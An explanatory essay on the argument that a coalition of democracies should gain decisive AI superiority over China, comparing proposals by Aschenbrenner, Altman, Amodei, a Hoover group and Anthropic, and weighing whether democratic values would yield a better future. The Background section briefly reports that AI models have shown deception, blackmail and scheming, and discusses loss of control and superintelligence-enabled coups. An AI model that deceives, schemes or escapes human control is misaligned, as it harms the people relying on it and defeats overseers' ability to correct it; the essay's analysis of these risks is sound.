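# The case for democracies gaining decisive AI superiority because of their values

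## What does it mean to seek decisive AI superiority for democracies?

Decisive AI superiority is a lead in artificial intelligence large enough for its holder to impose its will on rivals. Since 2024, several people from the AI industry, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, have argued that the United States and its democratic allies should get well ahead of authoritarian states in AI, especially China. How large a lead they want varies, sometimes within a single essay. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei calls the plan an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage in AI and offers other countries the technology's benefits in return for their support.

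Part of the case is the argument from values, which is that a group should hold decisive AI superiority because its values would lead to a better future than its rivals' values would. In this debate, democracy means liberal democracy, in which voters choose the government in contested elections, and rights, courts and a legislature limit the executive.

### Background

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Other writers speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does most mental work at least as well as people do, or of superintelligence, which far exceeds them. The difference matters because claims about decisive power are much easier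 to believe about superintelligence than about an AI that is only a very good engineer.

Compute is the industry's word for the advanced chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands dominate the supply of the best chips and of the machines that make them, and this gives their governments a lever. Washington has pulled it, with export controls that restrict sales of top AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition with China, credits the controls with protecting the American lead. Anthropic also complains that Chinese labs get round them through loopholes and through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy some of its abilities. (Anthropic competes with those labs, so it has a commercial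 interest in tighter rules.)

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer correct or stop them. Amodei thinks this is far from inevitable, but says AI models have already shown behaviours such as deception, blackmail and scheming. If people did lose control, the politics of the country that built the system would matter very little.

Lock-in happens when something such as a regime or a set of values becomes almost impossible to reverse. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police officers, who might refuse an order or join a coup. Aschenbrenner's essay series Situational Awareness (2024) describes robotic forces that obey a single leader perfectly, which would remove that weakness. An elected government with the same forces could also entrench itself.

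### How large a lead?

A modest lead is one measured in months. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, and Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A government that gets such a tool first can repair its own systems or break into others' before rivals have an equivalent. This advantage is useful, but it does not give that government command over other countries. The American lead over China was about this size in May 2026, when Anthropic estimated it at several months or more.

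A bargaining lead is large enough that other countries want what the leader has, cannot soon build it themselves, and will accept conditions to get it, though they can still refuse. Aschenbrenner's precedent is nuclear power. The United States helped other countries use the technology peacefully, and in return they accepted rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. With AI, the leader might offer a government new medicines and cheap AI services if it agreed to stop using AI to surveil its citizens. A government that refused would be poorer than if it had accepted, but its borders would be as safe as before. Anthropic's aim of a 12 to 24 month lead, as a route to "favorable terms" with authoritarian states, is most naturally read as a bargaining lead.

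When one side has decisive superiority, the other can no longer refuse its terms. Aschenbrenner's example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI systems doing research might fit decades of military progress into those years.

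But China and Russia, unlike Iraq, have nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7 per cent the size of the United States', but its nuclear forces still make it quite secure against invasion. To overcome this deterrent, an attacker would have to destroy or intercept practically every warhead at the first attempt, without a rehearsal. The defender could use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities.

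Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence could find the quietest submarines and build missile defences that work. Amodei is less sure, but considers the stakes too high to rely on deterrence. Fearon's argument seems stronger for AI not far beyond human ability. For superintelligence, nobody has much evidence either way, and Fearon admits he has no good answer if an AI could brainwash or extort a country's leaders.

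A country may be able to gain decisive superiority without war. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's older term, "decisive strategic advantage", covers any advantages "sufficient to enable" a state or other actor "to achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether the leading country in AI could gain such an advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

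### How a small lead might become a large one

Technological leads usually shrink because rivals copy the technology, hire the leader's staff and spy. A lead in AI may last longer, mainly because AI can do AI research. If a lab's own models take over much of its staff's work of writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next, the next model arrives sooner and does that work even better. In the full version of this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and builds its own successor.

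Suppose one lab is six months ahead of another, and research runs ten times faster once a lab's models can do all of it. In the six months after the leading lab reaches that point, it makes five years' worth of progress at the old pace, while its rival makes half a year's worth. The rival is still six months behind on the calendar, but the gap in capability has grown tenfold. How much a real lead would grow depends heavily on the size of the speed-up and on whether the rival can steal the results.

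This process is in its early stages. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. On a recurring test of making a small training program run faster, Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Claude remains much weaker at choosing which problems to work on.

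OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI effort for every day of human labour, although people had to step in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work on their own) were finishing 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failing three quarters of the hard coding tasks involved in serving models to users. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these numbers do, because compute and the work that is hardest to automate become the bottlenecks.

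Even a real speed-up may not produce lasting dominance. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models two competing economies to see when a head start fades and when it compounds. The model gives one bloc better AI, wider use of it and more hardware, and holds that advantage in place for 3 to 24 months before it decays. Imitation narrows the gap between the blocs, while learning from use, reinvested income and self-improving AI widen it.

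Sytsma ran the model thousands of times under very different assumptions. The blocs returned towards parity in roughly a fifth of runs, and the length of the head start hardly changed that share. In the other runs, a longer head start led to more extreme gaps. When investment responded quickly, the income gap reached a hundredfold within 20 years in 46 per cent of runs with a 3-month head start and 62 per cent with a 24-month one. Self-reinforcing AI progress occurred in 96 per cent of the hundredfold cases.

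Sytsma drew the assumptions evenly from wide ranges instead of estimating them, so these shares are not forecasts. The model also leaves out loss of control. Still, it suggests that extreme dominance depends far more on whether AI progress speeds up further AI progress than on a few extra months of head start.

### Values, self-defence and commerce

People often make two other arguments for a lead alongside the argument from values, and a reader who accepts one of the three can easily think the others follow.

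In the self-defence argument, a state needs enough AI to stop rivals who may use AI to attack or coerce it. This does not require the state to have better values than anyone else, so a Chinese general could make the same argument. The goal is safety, which parity might provide. Amodei doubts that parity would be enough, because only comparably powerful AI could counter powerful AI, and a leader's advantage might keep growing. If small leads do compound, self-defence starts to require superiority too.

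Amodei's 2024 essay combines self-defence and values in one sentence, arguing that democracies must set the terms for powerful AI both to stop authoritarians overpowering them and "to prevent human rights abuses within authoritarian countries". The second aim is far more ambitious, because a country can defend itself without having any power over how another government treats its own citizens.

The commercial argument is that American firms should supply the world's AI, which would bring jobs and revenue. It can conflict with the other two arguments over chip exports, since selling chips to China makes money. Amodei firmly rejects the commercial argument, and compares such sales to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing made the casings. Yet Anthropic's own policy paper counts worldwide distribution of American AI as one of four fronts in the competition, arguing that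 whoever supplies the technology gains influence over how people use it.

American security and profits give a bystander, such as someone in Indonesia, no particular reason to want the United States to have decisive AI superiority. Only the argument from values is meant to give bystanders such a reason, so it has to hold for Indonesians as well as Americans.

### Whose values?

"Democracies hold better values" can mean at least four things. The claim can be about what citizens would want AI to do in the world, or about institutions, such as elections and courts, that let a society notice and reverse its mistakes. It can also be about the leaders who would actually hold the power, or about the priorities that AI systems show in their behavior. Aschenbrenner's case is mostly about institutions. He says he does not know what the right values are, and trusts democracy because it leaves room for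 experiment and correction.

A democracy can have some of these four without the others. Voters may dislike mass surveillance while their government builds it. Good institutions may fail to restrain a leader if, as Amodei fears, AI tools need so few operators that nobody is left to refuse orders. Decent people working at a lab under a decent democratic government can still train a model that deceives its users. Evidence about one of the four, such as an opinion poll, is therefore weak evidence about the other three unless someone explains how the public's values come to shape the decisions and the AI systems.

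### The six premises

Set out in full, the argument from values needs six premises.

1. Advanced AI may give its holder decisive power. "May" is enough for the argument to start, since a serious chance of a rival's dominance would be worth a lot to avoid. But the smaller the chance, the less it makes sense to pay or risk for the lead, so Fearon's doubts count even if they fall short of a refutation.

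2. No safer arrangement is available. Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty fanciful, because a signatory could secretly race ahead and win everything within months. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a formal model in which a mutual halt can serve each superpower's own interest, provided its leaders think that losing control would cost enough. A balance of power is another candidate. Amodei's objection to it is that each bloc could still repress its own people indefinitely.

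3. A coalition of democracies would use that power better than the likely alternatives. Chinese dominance is only one of these. A coalition that would rule better than the Chinese Communist Party might still be worse for most countries than a world in which nobody rules.

4. The coalition can gain the lead and keep it. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that poor security at American labs would let China steal the key algorithms or the finished models. And since the most advanced models are American, it is an open question whether a coalition would hold the lead or just the United States.

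5. The coalition would stay democratic while holding it. Power over foreign rivals is also power over domestic ones. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) raises the prospect of "snap coups" by whoever controls a superintelligent system. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that even an American victory would probably not preserve liberal democracy, which would then depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people.

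6. The gain outweighs the added risk of the attempt. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name three dangers in racing: a rival may overtake, the race may set off a war, or humanity may lose control of the AI.

Some of the premises are in tension. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that if superintelligence is strong enough to overwhelm a rival's armed forces, as the first premise supposes, its makers will probably struggle to control it, which counts against the sixth. Aschenbrenner answers that a country two years ahead can stop for six months to work on safety, which a two-month lead would not allow. That is a good reason to prefer a long lead, but trying for one may not produce it, because the rival can respond by speeding up. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence yet, and they worry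 that an American sprint would change that.

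## Who has proposed it, and on what terms?

Four versions of the plan appeared between June and December 2024, each with a somewhat different purpose for the lead. Aschenbrenner wanted time to make superintelligence safe. Altman wanted other countries to build on American AI, and Amodei hoped to spread democracy. A group writing for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, mainly wanted protection against nasty surprises. By 2026, Amodei's company was describing something closer to a permanent contest with China than to the bargain he first proposed.

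### Aschenbrenner: win first, then offer a deal

Aschenbrenner made his case in June 2024, in a chapter of Situational Awareness titled "The Free World Must Prevail". He wants the United States and its allies to be about two years ahead of China when superintelligence arrives, partly so that they can slow down for safety work without losing their lead.

Aschenbrenner does not expect a treaty to hold while either side still has a chance of winning, because the temptation to cheat would be too strong. He contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building some more would have gained very little.

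The offer therefore comes once the United States is clearly going to win. It would promise not to interfere in the affairs of China and other adversaries, and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. Aschenbrenner hopes this would also prevent a last-ditch attack, since a country about to fall permanently behind has a strong reason to disable its rival's data centres while it still can.

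The promise of non-interference is awkward for the argument from values. Aschenbrenner describes the Chinese Communist Party's repression at length, including the camps for Uyghurs and the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms. Yet his deal, taken at face value, would leave the Party free to continue that repression. Chinese citizens would share in the benefits and face a lower risk of war, but would gain no new rights. The deal makes sense if the aim is to keep free countries free, which is most of what he argues for. He even allows that a Chinese government with superintelligence might leave other countries alone, though he doesn't want to rely on that.

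He also thinks anyone who holds superintelligence will feel a terrible temptation to crush dissent. He hopes the United States will stay true to the framers of its constitution, but he does not explain in the chapter how the constitution would restrain a president who commands a robot army.

### Altman: "no third option"

On 25 July 2024 the Washington Post published Altman's article *Who will control the future of AI?* In it, Altman describes two possible futures and says there is "no third option". In one, the United States and its allies spread AI and its benefits around the world. In the other, authoritarian governments use AI to entrench and extend their power, force foreign companies to hand over user data, and build new cyberweapons.

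Altman's plan, which Ma (2024) summarised in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*, has four steps. First, American companies would protect their models from theft. Second, they would work with the government to build far more data centres and power plants. Third, the government would set clear rules on AI exports and foreign investment. Fourth, new international bodies would set norms for AI, though Altman is least specific about this step. He suggests an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites, a body like the one that coordinates internet domain names, and an investment fund for countries that follow "democratic AI protocols". He also wants to give poorer countries a role and maintain a dialogue with China.

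Altman gives no figure for the lead and does not mention the coalition's armed forces. He expects countries to join because they want the technology, and thinks open-source models will attract more of them.

"No third option" is the weakest part of the article, because each of the two futures combines a claim about who leads with a claim about what the leader does. The United States could lead and keep most of the benefits for itself. Two blocs could stay roughly level, or governments could agree to slow down. Altman might answer that leads in AI compound, so a balance would not last, but he never makes that argument. An international agency that includes China also looks much like a third option. The claim that there is no third option matters because a democratic lead is much easier to defend if the only alternative is authoritarian dominance.

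### Amodei: the stick, the carrot and "eternal 1991"

*Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, is mostly about medicine and economic growth, and the entente strategy takes up only a few paragraphs. Amodei expects AI to improve health more or less by its nature, but he sees no strong reason to think it will favour democracy, since better propaganda and surveillance help autocrats. He therefore argues that democracies will have to act themselves if they want AI to favour freedom.

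The coalition would secure its own chip supply, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment to make them. It would then use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. It would also offer countries benefits, the carrot, in return for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated. Eventually those adversaries would be better off taking the same bargain and no longer competing with democracies than facing a superior enemy.

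Amodei compares this with Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal and an early form of the nuclear bargain that Aschenbrenner cites. He calls the two only "a bit analogous", and the caution is justified. A government that accepted the nuclear offer gave up a weapon but kept its political system, while an autocrat who joined Amodei's coalition might be agreeing to his own removal and would be much harder to persuade. Aschenbrenner's deal avoids this problem by promising non-interference, but it leaves the autocrat in place.

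The coalition's lead might be temporary at first, but Amodei hopes that, if everything goes well, democracies could make it last. He calls this outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed, when the political scientist Francis Fukuyama was arguing that liberal democracy had won for good. Amodei knows that history turned out differently.

He also describes how freedom might spread inside autocracies. Democracies could provide information and AI services that censors cannot block. Dissidents could have an AI adviser with the skills of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. Amodei thinks uncensored information would probably be enough without propaganda. But a government that stays in power by controlling information would surely regard this as an attack, so this part of the plan conflicts with the carrot.

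In a footnote, Amodei credits the name "entente" to a forthcoming paper of that title from RAND, an American policy research organisation, and says the paper lays out roughly the same strategy. The physicist Max Tegmark also attributes the term to RAND in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), which attacks the strategy as a race that only machines would win. RAND does not appear to have published the paper.

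Entente is not RAND's settled view either. In a RAND publication, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to focus on avoiding disaster and keeping its options open, whatever course AI takes. They say explicitly that this is not a strategy for winning the race. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* compares the competition to a marathon in which countries try to use AI widely, and rejects the idea of a sprint to AGI.

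### The Hoover essay: a coalition for defence

RAND's president, Jason Matheny, wrote the Hoover essay *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow et al., 2024) with the historian Philip Zelikow, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They want democracies to have an advantage in the most advanced AI, but their goal is more modest than Amodei's. They want governments to find out what the worst people in the world could do with the best AI models, and to prepare countermeasures.

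Some of this work would be dangerous in itself. The coalition might have to build AI models designed to do terrible harm, just as vaccine researchers sometimes have to grow the pathogens they hope to stop. Zelikow and colleagues compare the effort to a base camp on a mountain whose summit is AGI. They take no position on whether governments should push for AGI or how soon anyone might reach it.

Membership would come in three circles. A small core would do the secret work. It would start with the American and British AI safety institutes and admit other allies case by case. A wider group would include the countries that supply chips and other essentials, and China would be welcome if it set up its own safety institute. The widest circle would share scientific findings with everyone.

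Zelikow and colleagues also consider an AI version of Atoms for Peace but do not endorse it yet. They think it is too early to borrow from atomic energy in ways that formally divide the world into haves and have-nots, when the supposed haves have not worked out their own principles. Their caution is a useful corrective to Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who both rely on the nuclear precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union took 18 years to reach their first nuclear agreement, and did so only after the worst of the confrontation had passed.

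### How the position moved

In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek unsettled markets with a strong model that it had trained cheaply. Amodei argued in an essay that month, quoted in The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch*, that a more efficient model was no reason to loosen American chip controls, and that only well-enforced controls could stop China from getting millions of chips. In his account, the controls would determine whether the world was unipolar, with only the United States and its allies having powerful AI, or bipolar, with China having it too.

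On 26 January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as a 38-page sequel to the 2024 essay. He now wants democracies to "match and outclass" autocracies militarily, and to use their intelligence services to disrupt autocracies from the inside. He argues that a coalition that achieved predominance could "contain" autocracies and limit their worst uses of AI. His list of defences against autocracy no longer includes sharing benefits with rivals.

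His language about autocracy is also harsher. He suggests that some forms of AI-powered repression should count as crimes against humanity, and raises the possibility that autocracy is unacceptable once powerful AI exists. But he is also more worried about democracies. He ranks those with advanced AI as the second most serious threat, after the Chinese Communist Party, and wants firm limits on how they may use it at home.

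In its *2028* paper, published on 14 May 2026, Anthropic hopes for a scenario in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and their lead is growing. Every leading lab is American, and Chinese firms have few customers beyond a narrow group of autocracies. In the scenario it fears, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese AI is spreading quickly through poorer countries.

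The company also says the race has no finish line. It expects a continuing contest on four fronts: the quality of AI models, their use at home, their sale abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval that AI will bring. Yet the same paper calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" and describes a cycle in which a lead attracts allies, who then strengthen the lead. If that cycle works, the race will in practice end when China can no longer catch up. If it doesn't, the United States must defend its lead year after year, and Anthropic names no condition under which it could stop, whereas the race Aschenbrenner describes ends in a deal.

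Anthropic proposes talks with China on AI safety, which it expects to go better when the United States is far ahead. It argues that a close race would push labs to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It adds that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025.

The worry about haste is plausible, but a bid for dominance may also make the talks harder to hold. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports an example from Samm Sacks, who studies China at the think tank New America. Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said the line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. This is one anecdote, but Anthropic offers no example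 of the opposite.

Altman has changed his message less. In 2026 he still presented the choice as one between democratic and authoritarian AI, and still asked for more data centres and power. The main addition is international tools for slowing AI development if it begins to escape human control. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed a petition asking the US government to create them. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the petition, and he has discussed such tools with the White House. The tools would hardly work without China, so if Altman means it, he now accepts that the two sides might have to act together just when the lead matters most.

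### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Lead sought | Who belongs | Offer to rivals | Role of force | Stated safeguards | Values or security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, June 2024 | About two years | American-led alliance of democracies | Non-interference and shared benefits, once the US is clearly winning | Overwhelming superiority stands behind the deal | Time for safety work, secure labs, constitutional tradition | Mostly security |
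| Altman, July 2024 | No figure | American-led group of like-minded countries | Dialogue about norms | Not mentioned | Protection against theft, new international bodies | Both |
| Amodei, October 2024 | "Clear", perhaps temporary, ideally durable | Democracies, plus any country that supports them | Full benefits if they stop competing | Military superiority as the stick | Wise use of stick and carrot | Both, with most weight on values |
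| Zelikow and colleagues, December 2024 | An "advantage", no figure | US and UK first, others case by case | A place in the wider circles | Defence and countermeasures | Independent testing of models | Security |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Predominance, no figure | US and democratic allies | No share of benefits | Outclass, contain and disrupt | Limits on governments, scrutiny of AI companies | Both |
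| Anthropic, May 2026 | 12 to 24 months by 2028, no end date | American labs and allied chip suppliers | Safety talks | Deterrence | More time for testing and regulation | Mostly security |

Only Amodei's 2024 essay explains in any detail how people living under autocracies would become freer. In his 2026 essay, he hopes to limit the abuses they suffer, and Anthropic says, without much explanation, that American AI will make repression harder. The other proposals would mainly protect people who are already free. A supporter of the argument from values therefore cannot simply cite all six proposals as support. Most of them would still stand without the claim that democracies have better values, because the claim that China is dangerous is enough to support them.

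### Where Altman and Amodei differ

Altman's and Amodei's positions overlap somewhat more than The Next Web suggests when it says that Altman wants to win by spreading AI and Amodei wants to withhold the chips that make it possible. Altman's article also calls for export controls, and one of Anthropic's three policy requests is that the government promote American AI abroad.

Altman and Anthropic disagree more clearly about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Altman counted on open models to bring countries into the coalition, and OpenAI released two in August 2025. Anthropic warns that users can strip the safeguards from such models and then use them for cyberattacks or to help make biological weapons. Releasing open models to attract allies could therefore also help enemies, but keeping models closed could lead countries to adopt the ones Chinese labs give away.

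They also differ about force. Amodei writes openly about military superiority, while Altman's article describes a coalition with no army. Altman's version is more comfortable to read, but it leaves out what the coalition would do if an authoritarian government refused to cooperate.

### Does the race serve the companies?

Each man's proposal would benefit his own business. Altman's export policy would open markets for OpenAI, and the chip controls that Amodei wants would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essay. It now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, largely invested in the energy, chip and data centre companies that would profit from an AI race.

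An article in Transformer argues that the whole industry has used the race with China in this way. The article draws on a forthcoming paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned that a California bill on AI safety testing would hand China the lead. According to the New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

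OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration on AI policy mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data. It is very unlikely that every policy the company wants for itself is also necessary for beating China.

Transformer prints no reply from the companies, but their leaders' essays contain parts of one. Amodei lists AI companies among the threats, admitting that this is awkward for the head of one to say, and asks for close public scrutiny of them. His opposition to chip sales also conflicts with the version of the race story that suits chip makers. Altman implies that democracies lead in AI because their political system lets companies innovate, so what helps the companies helps democracy. This assumes that the companies' interests coincide with democracy's, which the critics doubt.

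Critics can have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that has also funded RAND and once gave OpenAI $30 million. Motives are often ambiguous. A cynic might run a fund like Aschenbrenner's, but so might someone who sincerely believed the essay.

Even a proven motive would not show that the argument is wrong, because anyone can check its premises and logic regardless of who made it. Critics of the companies themselves judge the argument separately from the motive. The Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for compulsory safety rules, agreed with Altman about the need for better cybersecurity and clear export controls in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), though it later dismissed his agenda as a request for more money in *Sam Altman's Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power*. Tegmark, who thinks the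 entente strategy could end in human extinction, mentions the profit motive and compares AI companies with tobacco and oil companies, but sets this aside to argue about whether anyone can control AGI.

The most damaging part of Transformer's article is also about China and would hold whatever the companies' motives were. China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and its government has not gathered the country's compute in one place, as a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" and, like Rendall and colleagues, fears that it could become real. The evidence about China is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, whose case depends on China joining a race to superintelligence. It is less serious for Anthropic, which could reply that an open-ended contest does not require China to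 be aiming for AGI.

Motive does matter when people have to take a company's word. A company that would gain from a race has reason to say one is under way whether or not it is, so the statement alone is weak evidence. Outsiders can check how many advanced chips China makes or read its published plans, but they can do much less to check a lab's private judgement that powerful AI is one or two years away. The urgency of all these proposals depends heavily on such judgements.

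## Why might a future led by democracies be better?

Supporters give four main reasons. Powerful AI could make an autocracy permanent. Open societies may be better at finding and correcting their moral mistakes. Elections and rights push governments to share wealth and tolerate dissent. A free press and independent courts can expose dangerous AI work. All four are good reasons to fear a world dominated by an autocracy, but much weaker reasons to prefer a world dominated by a democracy to one that nobody dominates.

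### Autocracy without enforcers

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow. Elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Armed drones under AI control would carry out such an order, along with cruelties that, as Amodei notes, human enforcers are often unwilling to commit.

AI could also stop most resistance before it became street protests. Amodei imagines a system that reads the world's electronic communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, even if they have never said so. Personal AI assistants, after years of learning about their users, could talk them out of disagreeing.

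Autocracies can also end when they lose wars, fall behind richer neighbours or split over who should succeed the leader. Decisive AI superiority would remove the first two threats, and an AI system could keep enforcing a leader's instructions after the leader died. An autocracy that dominated the world might therefore last indefinitely, whereas one that ruled only its own territory would still face outside pressure.

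An autocracy with decisive AI superiority might not be cruel. Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that Xi Jinping put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody can revolt against a ruler who controls AI this powerful. Oscar Delaney, who works on international AI governance, makes a similar guess about rule by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, posted under the name OscarD (2025). In the essay's scenario, tiny drones stop any violent rebellion, so the government has less reason to police what people say.

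But OscarD admits that authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control, even when they were secure. Repression would also take very little effort once machines did the work, so a ruler might keep it up to remove even a tiny risk. And some rulers want everyone to share their ideology even when they don't feel threatened. In *May I join this diaspora dissent community lol*, a Chinese machine-learning practitioner active among dissidents abroad describes China's zero-COVID policy as a first taste of life under a government with AGI.

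How much the rest of the world should worry depends partly on whether China would want to rule it. In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery argues that the fear of conquest is unfounded because China is not an aggressive nation, but distinguishes this from the fear that China would use AI to make its own government impossible to overthrow. China's record of restraint is only limited reassurance, because it has never had the means to dominate the world. It also invaded Vietnam in 1979 and claims Taiwan.

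Even if the enforcer argument is right, it shows only that no autocracy should have decisive AI superiority. Several evenly matched powers could also prevent an autocracy from gaining it. They would not free the people living in autocracies and, as Amodei points out, those people would suffer most from AI repression. But a dominant democracy would free them only if it chose to, and under the deal Aschenbrenner proposes, it would promise not to interfere.

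### Finding and correcting moral mistakes

OscarD expects average welfare under a permanent Chinese autocracy to be fairly high, partly because superintelligence could run a planned economy without disasters like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial drive, which led to a catastrophic famine. Persecuted minorities would also make up a tiny share of a population that might eventually reach trillions. This estimate is based only on welfare, and OscarD says the picture is considerably worse if one values rights or democracy for their own sake.

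Yet OscarD prefers an American lead, because a Chinese one would probably mean missing out on most of the future's potential value. A contributor to *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* says this is the main worry of people who want America to win, ahead of any difference in the risk of an AI takeover.

The worry makes sense only if a good future can be far worse than the best one. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that it can in the essay series *Better Futures* (2025). In "No Easy Eutopia", he and Fin Moorhouse define a near-best future as one at least 90 per cent as good as humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well. They think this is a narrow target, which even a rich world of free and happy people could miss through one serious mistake that they might never notice. Such a world might own digital minds as property when they deserved rights, or give them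 votes and lose everything distinctively human. It might also settle one solar system when filling a galaxy with flourishing lives would have been billions of times better.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a toy model. Five independent factors, which could include happiness, autonomy and diversity, each get a random score between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is the five scores multiplied together. The average factor scores 0.5, but the average future scores only about 0.03, which is 0.5 to the fifth power. A future better than three quarters of the others scores 0.034, about 7 per cent of the 0.48 scored by a future better than 99.9 per cent of them.

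In this model, a single low score can remove most of the future's value. If four factors score 0.9 and the fifth scores 0.1, the future is worth 0.07. Raising the fifth to 0.9 makes it worth 0.59, or nine times as much. If the value were the average of the scores, the same change would only raise it from 0.74 to 0.9. How much one bad factor matters therefore depends heavily on whether the factors multiply. Moorhouse and MacAskill think they often do. They draw an analogy with a person who has health, money and good relationships but also severe depression, and whose life may be far from the best available.

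A society's ability to find its mistakes could matter more than how well it starts out. A democracy lets critics publish, lets groups try different ways of living, and lets voters replace leaders who won't listen. OscarD credits the West with most of the recent moral progress in how people treat women, minorities and animals. OscarD also points out that Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage but is far more liberal, which suggests that institutions explain the difference more than culture does.

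The evidence for this is thin. When a commenter asked for support for the claim that moral philosophy is stronger in the West, OscarD called it "vibes-based". Another commenter, Kevin Xia, suggested that China might give up factory farming sooner than America. Its leaders could adopt meat substitutes simply because they were more efficient, while Americans fought over them as a political issue.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are also cautious about moral progress. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), their next essay in the series, notes that people with modern Western values will naturally see a history that led to those values as progress. Much of that progress came from people protesting and striking on their own behalf. Chickens cannot do that, and developers could design digital minds that never complain. Democracies have had a free press and elections throughout the rise of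 factory farming, which now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. A majority can also ban things that only a minority values, even if the minority is right.

Concentrated power still looks worse than democracy. Several people who read drafts of Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay thought a dictator with superintelligent advisers would work out what was good and do it. The two reply that the dictator might not ask what was good, or might dislike the answer. A small ruling group is also less likely to include anyone with the right moral view. If one person in a thousand held that view, a group of ten picked at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of including such a person. A country of a million would have about a thousand, who could at least campaign or bargain for their view.

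In the forum debate about OscarD's essay, a commenter called titotal objected that the essay treats the Party's values as fixed, although the outlook of China's leaders has changed massively several times in a century. OscarD answered that superintelligence could be used to stop such changes. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that if power is concentrated, what matters most is whether the few people who hold it want to become wiser. This applies to an American president or the head of an AI company as much as to the Party.

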